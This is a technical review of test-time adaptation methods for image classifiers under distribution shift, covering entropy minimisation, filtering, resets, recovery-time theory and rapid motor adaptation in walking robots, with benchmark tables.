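Tent's first tests on ImageNet-C took place under favourable conditions. The images came in shuffled batches of 64, each batch had only one type of corruption, and the network was reset to its original weights before the next corruption. A camera on a car or in a factory supplies images in a less convenient order.

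With very small batches, the new statistics describe individual pictures instead of the conditions. Even a large batch has this problem if its frames are correlated, as when a car follows the same lorry for a minute. In a batch of only zebras, for example, the channel that detects stripes has a high mean, and when the layer subtracts that mean, it removes much of the evidence that the pictures show zebras. Changing class frequencies have a similar but milder effect. If foggy and noisy pictures arrive in the same batch, the layer uses an average that suits neither.

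Niu and colleagues tested Tent on a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation, which correctly classified 18.0 percent of the most severely corrupted photographs without adaptation. Tent reduced this to 2.1 percent when the photographs arrived sorted by class, and to 0.1 percent when they arrived one at a time, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

Other networks use group or layer normalisation, which calculates statistics within each picture rather than across the batch. These networks were more stable, but the entropy step could still make them collapse. On photographs sorted by class, for instance, Tent raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with group normalisation from 28.4 to 49.4 percent under pixelation but lowered it from 33.6 to 1.8 percent in fog, a difference that an average over corruptions would hide.

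Irrelevant inputs are another risk. A classifier's probabilities add up to one, so it has to divide them among its known classes even if the picture shows only a hand in front of the lens. Tent then makes the classifier more confident in a wrong class, such as "mushroom". *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) mentions a few methods that raise entropy instead of lowering it, including AUTO, which updates the model on inputs from unknown classes. This requires first deciding, without labels, which inputs are unknown.

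### Filtering, flat minima and averaged teachers

One remedy is to learn only from predictions that are fairly certain. EATA, a method from 2022, skips every picture whose prediction has an entropy above 0.4 times the maximum. With 1,000 classes the limit is 2.76 nats, about the entropy of a prediction split evenly between 16 classes. Among the remaining pictures, EATA emphasises those with the most certain predictions. It also skips pictures whose predictions resemble the average of earlier ones, so that a long run of similar frames has less influence, and it adds a penalty for moving the network's weights away from their original values.

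In the cat-and-dog example, the same limit would admit only predictions with at least 92 percent confidence, well above the turning point of 82 percent. Filtering can therefore prevent a bias from growing if enough pictures of both classes pass the filter, but it cannot remove confident mistakes.

SAR, from 2023, uses the same entropy filter and also looks for flat minima, which are settings of the weights where small changes hardly affect the entropy. Its objective resembles adversarial training, except that the worst-case change applies to the weights θ and not to the pixels:

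min_θ max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} H(θ + ε)

For each batch, SAR moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the entropy of the predictions fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the weights as they were before the move. This steers the model towards a flat minimum, where a misleading image with a large gradient does less harm. SAR also restores the weights from before adaptation if the average entropy falls too low.

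Niu and colleagues' 2025 extension, SAR², monitors the features that the last layer uses to classify. It stores the average features of each predicted class and then averages these averages. An unbiased classifier should give every class equal probability at this central point, so SAR² penalises any shortfall of the entropy there from its maximum. With two classes, a prediction of 0.5 and 0.5 has no penalty, while one of 0.9 and 0.1 has a penalty of 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. This bias accelerated early in the runs that later collapsed, so it gives an earlier warning than the size of the weights does. A second penalty discourages features that rise and fall together.

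The table shows accuracy in percent on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The ResNet-50 uses group normalisation, and the vision transformer (ViT) uses layer normalisation.

| Method | ResNet-50, sorted by class | ResNet-50, one at a time | ResNet-50, mixed corruptions | ViT, sorted by class | ViT, one at a time | ViT, mixed corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
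| Tent | 22.0 | 21.5 | 13.4 | 47.3 | 47.7 | 16.5 |
| EATA | 31.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 49.9 | 46.6 | 55.7 |
| SAR | 37.2 | 34.5 | 38.3 | 58.0 | 56.3 | 57.1 |
| SAR² | 51.7 | 53.8 | 43.3 | 64.6 | 67.4 | 61.2 |

SAR improves on EATA in five of the six columns, though sometimes only slightly. SAR² gains between 4 and 19 points over SAR but takes about twice as long. For 50,000 pictures on one graphics processor, Tent needed 110 seconds, EATA 114, SAR 115 and SAR² 226. SAR is nearly as fast as Tent because the filter lets it skip the update for three quarters of the pictures.

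CoTTA, from 2022, uses two copies of the network, a teacher and a student. The teacher changes slowly because its weights are a running average of the student's. It labels several altered versions of each picture, and the student learns from the average of these labels. Averaging smooths out single errors but not persistent ones, so CoTTA also resets a random 0.1 percent of the weights to their original values at every step. After 1,000 steps, a given weight has a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never having been reset.

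### A test with 7.5 million pictures

Researchers had usually tested long-term adaptation by showing a classifier the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C one after another, 750,000 pictures in all. Press and colleagues argued that this test was too short to reveal a slow collapse in accuracy. Because the corruptions differ in difficulty, a fall in accuracy may also only mean that the pictures have become harder. The test switches abruptly from one corruption to the next, whereas changes such as dusk or dust building up on a lens are gradual.

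The Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC) test applies two corruptions to each picture and gradually strengthens one while weakening the other. To keep the difficulty constant, its designers first measured the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on every combination of two corruptions and their severities, which took 463 million corrupted pictures. They then chose sequences at three difficulty levels, along which this network's accuracy stays near 34, 17 or 2 percent. If an adapting model's accuracy declines along such a sequence, the likely cause is the adaptation. Each run has 7.5 million pictures, and each level has nine runs with different orders and speeds of change.

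They also proposed a deliberately simple remedy, RDumb. It uses EATA's filters and weighting but not its penalty on changing the network's weights, a combination known as ETA, and restores the original network after every 1,000 batches of 64 pictures. The table gives a ResNet-50's average accuracy in percent.

| Method | 15 corruptions in a row | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
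| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

On CCC, Tent and CoTTA did worse than no adaptation at every level. ETA had looked stable on the shorter test but fell to 1.1 percent on the medium level. Since RDumb differs from ETA only in its resets, these account for the whole difference between 1.1 and 38.9 percent. New statistics without any learning beat Tent, CoTTA and ETA at all three levels, because the calculation starts afresh with every batch and no errors can build up. (The batches were large and shuffled, which suits this method.)

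CoTTA and RDumb both return each weight to its original value about once in 1,000 steps on average. But CoTTA never returns all the weights together, as RDumb does, so its restored weights always work alongside others that have already drifted. The two methods also use different losses and learning rates.

EATA was the only earlier learning method that kept scoring above the unadapted ResNet-50, and the gap between EATA and RDumb on the hard level is within the variation between runs. But with a vision transformer on the medium level, EATA scored 38.5 percent, compared with 42.0 percent without adaptation and 50.2 percent with RDumb. Even with RDumb's resets, one of the nine network designs, a Swin transformer, did worse on the hard level than it did without adaptation, scoring 8.0 percent instead of 9.3.

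Press and colleagues also applied RDumb to a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix. On the medium level, AugMix alone raised accuracy from 17.3 to 27.9 percent, RDumb alone raised it to 38.9, and the two together raised it to 47.0. The combined gain of 29.7 points is close to the sum of the separate gains, 10.6 and 21.6, so developers have good reason to use both. On the hard level, no version of the ResNet-50 was accurate enough for practical use, and a system given such pictures would do better to issue a warning or stop.

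Frequent resets reduce accuracy less than one might expect because ETA adapts quickly. On corruptions set aside for tuning, its accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 batches, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. A network reset every 1,000 batches is therefore near its best accuracy most of the time.

### When and where to reset

A fixed schedule resets the network regardless of how well it is performing. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that RDumb's accuracy drops sharply after each reset, and that a single interval is unlikely to suit every case. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) try to solve both problems by resetting only part of the network, and only when the network is at risk of collapse.

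Their method, ASR, averages the class scores over each batch, converts the average to probabilities p, and calculates the concentration

C = Σ p ln p.

C is the entropy of the predictions across classes with its sign reversed, so it rises when the predictions concentrate in a few classes. With four classes, an even spread gives −1.39, while 85 percent for one class and 5 percent for each of the others gives −0.59. ASR triggers a reset when C exceeds its running average. It restores layers starting from the output end, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin, and it restores more layers the further C is above the average. With 15 layers and a reset share of one half, it would restore the last eight. A penalty then pulls the weights found to be important under earlier conditions back towards their accumulated values.

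High concentration can also be correct, for example on a motorway with only lorries. The running average helps because it also rises if the skew lasts. Lim and colleagues also found that false alarms did little harm. Accuracy improved when they lowered the threshold, even though this caused more false alarms.

They added periodic resets and ASR to three existing methods. One of them, ROID (2024), keeps blending the adapted weights with the original ones. The figures are again accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50 on CCC.

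| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ETA with periodic reset | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA with ASR | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| EATA | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |
| EATA with periodic reset | 50.0 | 39.9 | 11.1 |
| EATA with ASR | 50.4 | 40.8 | 16.2 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID with periodic reset | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
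| ROID with ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

ASR beats periodic resets by 0.5 to 3 points on the easy and medium levels and by 5 to 7 points on the hard level. With ROID on a vision transformer, its advantage on the hard level shrank to 2.4 points (28.1 against 25.7 percent). ReservoirTTA, a 2025 method, was sometimes a better addition than ASR. It brought EATA to 51.5 percent on the easy level and 42.0 percent on the medium level, but only to 7.6 percent on the hard level.

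Lim and colleagues reran all the methods in their own software. EATA scored 0.8 percent on the hard level, compared with the 8.7 percent Press and colleagues had reported, even though the unadapted network scored nearly the same in both studies. Whatever the reason, a method whose results vary this much between laboratories is risky to deploy.

Both parts of ASR seem to matter. ROID's accuracy on the hard level fell from 21.4 to 17.2 percent when the researchers replaced ASR's trigger with a fixed interval of 20,000 batches, and to 16.0 percent when they kept the trigger but restored the whole network each time. When they varied the duration of each corruption at random, periodic resets slightly lowered ROID's accuracy on the hard level, from 16.5 to 16.0 percent, while ASR raised it to 21.6 percent. Weather does not change at regular intervals either, so this result supports the objection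 to fixed schedules.

### Adapting to one picture at a time

ASR measures concentration over a batch, and its accuracy falls as batches get smaller. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) introduces OriTTA, a method for images that arrive one at a time and in any order. Because the network's last layer stays fixed during adaptation, the boundaries between classes stay in place when a corruption moves the features that this layer receives. OriTTA can therefore use those boundaries to work out where the features of each class should be, without any new data.

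Before the network goes into use, the program prepares a target for each class:

1. It makes one artificial picture per class, starting from random pixels and changing them until the network is as confident as possible.
2. It finds a central point where the scores of all classes are nearly equal and which lies close to the average features of these pictures.
3. From there it moves in the direction that raises the score of each class most, relative to the average score, and places that class's target at a fixed distance.

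In use, the program learns from an image only if its features lie in a cone around the direction of the predicted class and are among the 20% closest to the target. It then adjusts the normalisation scales and shifts to move such features towards that direction, but not too far out. These updates don't use entropy.

The program also stores one picture for every class. From time to time it classifies them all again, and if more than a quarter end up in the same class, it restores the original network. This test avoids the ambiguity in ASR's trigger. A motorway full of lorries makes the incoming predictions one-sided, but a working network should still assign the stored pictures to many different classes.

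The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity for a ResNet-50 with group normalisation that receives one image at a time. In the first two columns of figures, the network restarts for each corruption. In the last two, it adapts through all 15 corruptions without scheduled restarts. ReCAP is an entropy-based method from 2025.

| Method | Restart, shuffled | Restart, sorted by class | Continuous, shuffled | Continuous, sorted by class |
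|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 24.1 | 24.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| EATA | 38.2 | 30.8 | 27.3 | 7.6 |
| SAR | 35.9 | 35.9 | 12.7 | 21.6 |
| ReCAP | 46.9 | 46.3 | 13.9 | 10.9 |
| OriTTA | 49.6 | 49.0 | 40.8 | about 42 |

The same kind of network scored 30.6 percent without adaptation in Niu and colleagues' tests. All four older methods in the table scored below that baseline when they ran continuously, and OriTTA scored at least 10 points above it.

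Average accuracy can also hide differences between runs of the same method. Hwang and colleagues repeated the fog test 100 times, each time with the pictures in a different order. ReCAP averaged 39.2 percent, but it ended below 5 percent in 33 of the runs, so the others must have averaged about 58 percent. Two other recent methods collapsed in 62 and 66 runs. EATA, SAR and OriTTA never collapsed, although 100 runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate of up to about 3 percent.

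The comparison leaves out SAR², periodic resets and ASR, which weakens the claim that OriTTA is the most accurate method for single pictures. On shuffled single pictures with restarts, SAR² reached 53.8 percent in the study by Niu and colleagues, while OriTTA reached 49.6 percent in its own study. The conditions were probably similar, because ReCAP scored almost the same in both studies (46.4 and 46.9 percent). The case for OriTTA's stability in continuous use is stronger, but the size of that advantage is unclear without a direct test against SAR² and ASR.

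### Choosing the settings without labels

All these methods have settings, such as the learning rate, the entropy limit and the reset interval. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports that final accuracy depended crucially on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, for every model and method it studied. With well-chosen settings, very simple methods could match sophisticated ones. Researchers who choose the settings that give the best accuracy on the test pictures use labels that a deployed model would not have, so their results are too optimistic.

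Entropy is a poor substitute for labels when choosing settings such as the learning rate. A collapsed model has the lowest entropy of all, so developers who pick the learning rate that gives the lowest entropy might well pick the one that destroys the model. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński, 2024) compared several ways of choosing settings without test labels. These worked reasonably well in most cases, but the only strategies that worked consistently had some supervision, from either a few labelled test images or the original training data.

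The only adaptation method in their study that was robust to the choice of settings returns to the original network at every step, so neither errors nor useful changes can accumulate. MEMO, which works this way, adapts the network to many altered copies of a single picture and then resets it. In Niu and colleagues' tests with single pictures, MEMO raised accuracy from 30.6 to 31.2 percent on the ResNet-50 and from 29.9 to 39.1 percent on the vision transformer, but took about 500 times as long as Tent.

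One reply to the objection is to tune on other corruptions. ImageNet-C comes with four extra ones for this purpose, and Press and colleagues used them to choose RDumb's interval:

| Batches between resets | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 42.1 | 44.4 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 46.5 | 46.4 |

RDumb's reset interval hardly matters between 500 and 2,000 batches. When the entropy limit was badly chosen, at 0.7 times the maximum, EATA's accuracy on CCC fell almost to chance, while RDumb's did not. But the extra corruptions used for tuning are artificial and resemble those in the test, so settings that work well on them may not suit mud on a lens or a stream with long runs of one class.

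Lim and colleagues chose ASR's settings on 5 percent of one run at CCC's hard level and then used them everywhere. That is little labelled data, and the good results on other tests are reassuring, but ASR gained most at the level where they had tuned it. OriTTA takes most of its quantities from the original network and uses the same constants for all networks and datasets, so it needs no tuning for each new one. However, its designers presumably knew the standard benchmarks when they chose values such as a quarter of the stored pictures.

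Developers can also try to estimate accuracy without labels. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes AETTA, a method that runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how often the predictions disagree. A network that has collapsed into calling everything a bottle may do so whichever parts are switched off, so the estimate needs a separate check on how varied the predictions are.

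A few labels from the actual conditions would answer much of the objection. With 100 labelled pictures, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 40 percent to 2 percent, but not to choose between reset intervals of 1,000 and 2,000 batches, whose accuracies differ by 0.3 points. Developers could run an unadapted copy of the network on the same pictures and go back to it whenever it is clearly more accurate.

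## How fast a model can recover after a shift

Lim and colleagues measured how long a network takes to recover after RDumb resets it to its original weights. About 40 percent of these resets lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.6 percentage points, and the network then took an average of 214 batches to return to its best accuracy from just before the reset. With ASR, which restores only some of the layers, harmful resets lowered accuracy by an average of 2.5 points and recovery took 32 batches.

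At 64 pictures per batch, 214 batches contain about 13,700 pictures. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second needs over seven minutes to supply them. Processing them would take only about 18 seconds at the speed Lim and colleagues report for the same method without resets. On slower hardware, computing time also matters. *Tempora* (2026) criticizes tests of adaptation for usually assuming unlimited processing time, since a prediction that arrives too late is useless.

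Zhou and colleagues looked for the theoretical minimum number of steps any method needs to recover from a shift if it can learn only from the gradient of a proxy loss on unlabelled data.

### Regret and recovery time

A model's excess loss is its loss minus that of a good reference model, and its regret is the sum of its excess loss over all time steps. Suppose one model has an excess loss of 0.05 at each of 10,000 steps, while another has an excess loss of 1 for 500 consecutive steps and 0 for the other 9,500. Both have a regret of 500. If an excess loss of 0.1 is tolerable, the first model is always good enough, but the second is unusable for those 500 steps.

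Zhou and colleagues therefore define recovery complexity. A shift occurs at step 1, and the conditions then stay the same. For a target excess loss e and a permitted failure probability p, the recovery complexity is

τ(e, p) = the smallest t such that P(Eᵤ > e) ≤ p at every step u ≥ t,

where Eᵤ is the excess loss at step u. The condition has to hold at every later step, so a brief lucky improvement does not count. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more lenient definition, the first time that performance reaches the target after its lowest point. A model that reaches the target at step 20, gets worse again and settles at step 200 has a recovery time of about 20 by that definition and 200 by the stricter one.

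Recovery complexity also leaves out how poorly the model performs in the meantime. Shaker and Hüllermeier, in *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-Stationary Data Streams*, measure both the duration of recovery and the largest drop in performance. The duration starts when performance falls below 95 percent of its level on the old data and ends when it reaches 95 percent of what the same learner achieves when it trains on the new data from the start.

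A model can recover by Zhou and colleagues' definition and still be inaccurate. They measure recovery against a reference model, which has the lowest proxy loss within a limited distance of the original weights. If that reference model is right 20 percent of the time, a model that matches it counts as recovered.

### Alignment, batch size and the target

How fast a model recovers depends on how well the proxy loss ψ agrees with the true loss ℓ. Zhou and colleagues assume that the slopes of the two losses satisfy

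∇ψ · ∇ℓ ≥ a‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ.

The number a is the strength of the alignment. If the proxy's slope is always half the true slope, a is 0.5 and the bias term ζ is zero. If a were negative, following the proxy could increase the true loss. The bias term allows for small errors in the proxy, which matter most near the best weights, where the true slope is small.

With no bias, every method of this kind needs at least on the order of

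C / (B a² e)

steps, where B is the batch size and C measures the correlation between successive inputs. Zhou and colleagues prove this by constructing two possible worlds after the shift, so far apart that no single setting of the weights is good enough in both. A method has to find out which world it is in, and each batch supplies only a little evidence.

They also analyse the simplest method, which takes one step of fixed size down the proxy's slope for each batch. If the bias is small enough, it recovers within the order of

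(C / (B a² e)) · log((Δ + e)/e)

steps, where Δ is a limit on the size of the shift. The two bounds differ only by the logarithm if the failure probability p is fixed. They do not match in p, however. Reducing p from 5 to 1 percent makes the full upper bound more than five times as large but raises the lower bound by less than a fifth.

The alignment strength a is squared in the bound for two reasons. Each step makes progress in proportion to a. Noise in the slopes also makes the weights jitter around their intended values, and a weaker signal requires smaller steps to keep this jitter within the target. Halving a therefore makes recovery take four times as long. The right step size depends on a, which developers cannot measure without labels, so a deployed system will probably take longer to recover than the bound.

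The number of update steps a model needs to recover, τ, is proportional to 1/B, where B is the batch size, so the number of pictures it needs, Bτ, is the same for any batch size. If the pictures come from a camera with a fixed frame rate, larger batches reduce the number of updates without making recovery any faster.

In the formula, recovery time grows slowly with the size of the shift. With a target of 0.1, a shift of 0.9 gives a logarithm of 2.3 and a shift of 9.9 gives 4.6, so a shift eleven times as large only doubles the time. This assumes that the alignment stays the same. A severe corruption probably weakens it, because the model learns from more wrong predictions. In *EmbodiTTA*, Ma, Kwon and Ma (2025) adapted networks to snowy pictures from different starting points. A network that had learned from bright pictures started at 85 percent accuracy on snow and reached a stable accuracy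 within four batches. One that had learned from pictures with zoom blur started at 72 percent and needed more than ten.

### Correlated pictures

Successive frames from a camera resemble each other, so a batch of them contains less information than its size suggests. Zhou and colleagues assume that the influence of the past on pictures i steps later shrinks at least as fast as r²ⁱ, for some r below 1. The correlation between the slopes from two pictures i steps apart is then at most 2rⁱ. Adding up these correlations over all pairs in a batch gives

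C = 1 + 4r/(1 − r),

and a batch of B pictures is worth at least as much as B/C independent ones. With r = 0.5, C is 5, so a batch of 64 informs like about 13 independent pictures. With r = 0.9, C is 37, and the same batch informs like fewer than 2.

Using only every tenth frame reduces r from 0.9 to 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, and C to about 3.1. A batch of 64 such frames is worth about 20 independent pictures but takes as long to collect as 640 consecutive frames, which are worth about 17. Skipping frames therefore saves computation and hardly affects the recovery time.

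### The error that remains

A biased proxy leaves an error that more time does not remove. Suppose a model has a single weight w and its true loss after a shift is ½(w − 3)². If the slope of the proxy is 0.2(w − 3) + 0.1, the slope is zero at w = 2.5, so the model stops there with a true loss of 0.125. In general, the remaining loss is at most ζ/(2aμ), where μ describes how strongly the losses curve.

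Zhou and colleagues go further and say that if ζ/(aμ) is larger than ep/2, no algorithm can guarantee recovery. Their proof does not establish this. It shows that a smaller bias is enough for their simple method to succeed, not that every method fails with a larger one. In the example, small enough steps bring the weight as close to 2.5 as anyone likes, and the model then counts as recovered because 2.5 is also the reference. With bias, the lower bound becomes

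C / (B a (√(ζ + 2ae) + √ζ)²),

which gets smaller as ζ grows, so it cannot show that recovery is impossible either. The bias limits how good the reference model is, and a developer would notice it as poor accuracy after recovery.

### Many shifts in a row

For a long stream, Zhou and colleagues bound the share of steps at which the excess loss is above the target. If K shifts divide T steps into stationary stretches, and the model recovers within τ steps after each shift and at the start, this share is on average at most

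p + (K + 1)τ/T.

The calculation counts as bad every step during a recovery and up to a share p of the other steps. Suppose there are 9 shifts in 10,000 steps, each recovery takes 50 steps, and p is 5 percent. The shifts divide the steps into 10 periods, each counted as starting with a recovery, so up to 0.05 + 10 × 50/10,000 = 10 percent of the steps can be bad. With 99 shifts, the limit rises to 55 percent. If shifts come less than 50 steps apart, the model may never recover.

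Limiting the number of bad steps also limits regret. If the excess loss never exceeds 5 and is above a target of 0.1 on at most 10 percent of steps, the average excess stays below 0.1 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.6. A limit on regret does not necessarily prevent many bad steps, as the example of the model with 500 bad steps in a row showed.

The theory approximates gradual drift, such as the fading of light at dusk, as a series of separate shifts. One distribution serves as the reference until the true distribution has moved more than Δ/2 away from it. This counts as a shift, and a new reference replaces the old one. If the total drift is 5, there are at most 10 such shifts at Δ = 1 and 20 at Δ = 0.5. A smaller Δ follows the drift more closely but adds more recovery periods.

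This extension has two weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues assume without proof that a model on the drifting stream recovers on every stair. They also require that the stream moves by at most Δ/2 in any single step and that the target loss is larger than a constant times Δ. A sudden change of size s therefore requires a Δ of at least 2s. The smallest permitted target is then as large as the most excess loss that the change can add to a model that was perfectly adapted before it, so that model would meet the target without adapting. For sudden changes, only the simple count over stationary stretches is useful.

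### Experiments with one weight and with photographs

Zhou and colleagues simulated a model with one weight whose best value jumps from 0 to 3. The table gives the average recovery time over 100 runs for different alignment strengths and batch sizes, with independent samples.

| Alignment strength a | Batch size | Lower bound (steps) | Measured recovery (steps) | Samples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
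| 0.05 | 16 | 59.0 | 322 | 5,152 |
| 0.10 | 16 | 15.6 | 77 | 1,232 |
| 0.20 | 16 | 4.1 | 19 | 304 |
| 0.50 | 16 | 0.7 | 4 | 64 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 65.2 | 323.5 | 324 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 16.3 | 82 | 328 |
| 0.20 | 64 | 1.0 | 6 | 384 |

Doubling a from 0.05 to 0.10 or from 0.10 to 0.20 cut the time to about a quarter, as the formula predicts, and at a = 0.20 the number of samples hardly depended on the batch size. But the simulation was built to satisfy the assumptions, so it confirms the algebra but cannot show whether the assumptions hold for a real network.

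On photographs, the study measured alignment and accuracy but not recovery time. It measured alignment by comparing the slope of the entropy, which Tent minimises, with the slope of the true loss, which requires labels to compute. In some of the ImageNet-C streams, pictures of the same class tended to arrive together.

| Pictures | Order | Measured alignment | Change in accuracy with Tent (points) | Corruptions improved, of 15 |
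|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Shuffled | +0.066 | +23.0 | 15 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Shuffled | +0.705 | +14.1 | 15 |
| ImageNet-C | Shuffled | +0.171 | +14.7 | 15 |
| ImageNet-C | Weakly correlated | +0.157 | +13.7 | 15 |
| ImageNet-C | More correlated | +0.090 | +3.6 | 12 |
| ImageNet-C | Strongly correlated | −0.028 | −12.7 | 0 |

Across the ImageNet-C corruptions, alignment and accuracy fell together, and Tent made the model worse on every corruption with negative alignment. In the theory, correlation only slows recovery, through C, but in this experiment it also reversed the direction of learning, which more time cannot fix.

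Zhou and colleagues also associate stronger alignment with larger gains, but the three datasets do not support this, because CIFAR-10-C has the weakest alignment of the shuffled streams and the largest gain. Most of Tent's gain on small photographs comes from its new normalisation statistics rather than the entropy step. Those statistics may also explain part of the loss on the strongly correlated stream, where batches contain few classes.

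### Where the assumptions fail

The theory assumes that the proxy loss is shaped like a bowl around the original weights and that the adapting model stays inside this bowl. These assumptions rule out collapse, so the bounds describe how long a successful recovery takes but cannot predict whether recovery will succeed.

The decision boundary with the lowest entropy is often not the most accurate one. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) gives an example with two equally common classes, whose inputs follow normal distributions with means −1 and +1 and variance 1. The best boundary is at zero, but the boundary with the lowest entropy is so far away that the classifier gives every input the same label, even though the data have not shifted. The classes overlap so much that many predictions are uncertain, and the average entropy has a local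 peak at the best boundary. A model that minimises entropy therefore moves away from that boundary as soon as anything disturbs it.

Sudden changes are common outside the laboratory. Ma and colleagues ran a classifier on a stream of images from a robotics dataset. When the scene changed from indoors to outdoors, accuracy fell from 94 to 49 percent, even though the objects stayed the same.

The lower bound also applies only to methods that learn from noisy slopes of the proxy, and many practical systems have other information. Normalisation statistics can be updated without a slope, some robots adapt without changing any weights during use, and forecasting systems eventually receive the true values, which serve as labels. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) used these values to correct the output of fixed forecasting models with a Kalman filter, a standard method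 for updating estimates as measurements arrive. The filter absorbed a lasting change within 96 time steps, the length of one forecast. But with feedback that a deployed system could obtain, the corrected forecasts were less accurate than the uncorrected ones in 29 of 30 comparisons.

### Detecting the shift first

A system can also leave the model unchanged until it detects a shift. This avoids harmful updates while conditions are stable, but detection takes time. Ma and colleagues track a running average of the entropy, giving each new picture a weight of 0.5 percent, and start adapting when the average rises far enough above its usual level. When the entropy jumps suddenly, the average covers half the distance to the new level in 138 pictures and 90 percent in about 460. That is about two to seven batches of 64, similar to the time their networks took to adapt.

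Bar and colleagues detect shifts by betting with imaginary money. For each picture, the program calculates the share u of training-like pictures with lower entropy and multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ(u − 0.5), where λ is a stake fixed beforehand. Without a shift, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the bets break even on average, and the wealth has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 times its initial value. If a corruption raises u to 0.9 for every picture, a stake of 1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 each time, bringing it above 20 times its initial value after nine pictures. The method uses the accumulated evidence to steer the updates so that the entropies return to their usual distribution instead of falling as low as possible.

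The limit on false alarms holds only if the order of the data carries no information, which is not the case for correlated data. Han and colleagues tested a related betting monitor that watched the errors of their adapting forecasters. It raised at least one alarm in each of 135 runs on data with no added faults. Real data may contain genuine changes, so they also simulated data without any. Successive forecasts of 96 steps share 95 of their true values, so one unusual value affects many errors in a row. In these simulations, this overlap alone increased the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59.

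When a model adapts, its errors soon return to normal, which can also make a shift harder to detect from those errors. The unadapted forecaster's errors stayed high after a lasting change, so monitoring an unadapted copy allows more time to detect such a change.

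## Walking robots and drones that adapt within a second

Robots get feedback that photograph classifiers lack. When a controller commands a knee joint to bend by ten degrees and it bends by only seven, the difference carries information about the load, the ground or the motor, and nobody has to label it. Some walking robots and drones use such differences to adapt in less than a second. They do this without updating a network's weights, whereas Tent and its successors update weights to learn from unlabelled pictures.

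### One policy for all conditions

A robot's policy is the function that turns its sensor readings into commands for the motors. Developers often train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward, for example by moving the robot forward without falling. Training involves so many falls that it would break a real robot, so most of it happens in simulation. But no simulator reproduces the friction, the motors and the ground exactly, and a policy can overfit to the simulator's version of them.

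Domain randomisation is the standard remedy. During training, the simulator repeatedly draws new values for friction, weight, motor strength and sensor noise, so the policy has to work across the whole range. This is data augmentation applied to physics, and it works if real conditions fall within that range.

The usual objection is that such a policy becomes over-cautious. A robot that cannot tell whether a floor is dry or icy must take short, careful steps on both, because a fall is worse than a slow step. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, argue that domain randomisation trades performance for robustness. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, add that it optimises average performance over many conditions instead of precise control in any one of them. A wider range of training conditions protects against more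 surprises but forces a worse compromise, just as stronger noise did for the one-weight model.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Kumar and colleagues kept the randomised training but gave the policy information about the current conditions. Their robot, the A1 from the company Unitree, has four legs with three motors each and weighs about 12 kg. It walks blind, using only its joint sensors, its tilt and the contact of its feet with the ground. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, works as follows:

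1. The simulator knows 17 values that a real robot does not: the extra mass and its position (3 values), the strength of each motor (12), the friction and the height of the ground. An encoder network μ compresses these values e into 8 numbers, z = μ(e).
2. The base policy receives z, 30 sensor readings and its own previous command, and sets a target position for each of the 12 joints. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so the 8 numbers come to hold whatever helps with walking.
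3. A second network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate z from the readings and commands of the last 0.5 seconds. Its training minimises ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is the estimate.
4. On the real robot, the policy issues commands 100 times a second and the adaptation module updates ẑ 10 times a second. The policy always uses the latest estimate.

The two speeds suit a small onboard computer, and they do little harm because friction and load change much less often than the position of a leg. Kumar and colleagues also tried a single network that maps the history directly to commands. The simulated robot walked unnaturally with this network, and the onboard computer could run it only 10 times a second.

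The compression helps because different causes can have the same effect. A heavier load and weaker motors may both make the legs sag, and the robot needs to push harder in either case, so it does not have to distinguish between them.

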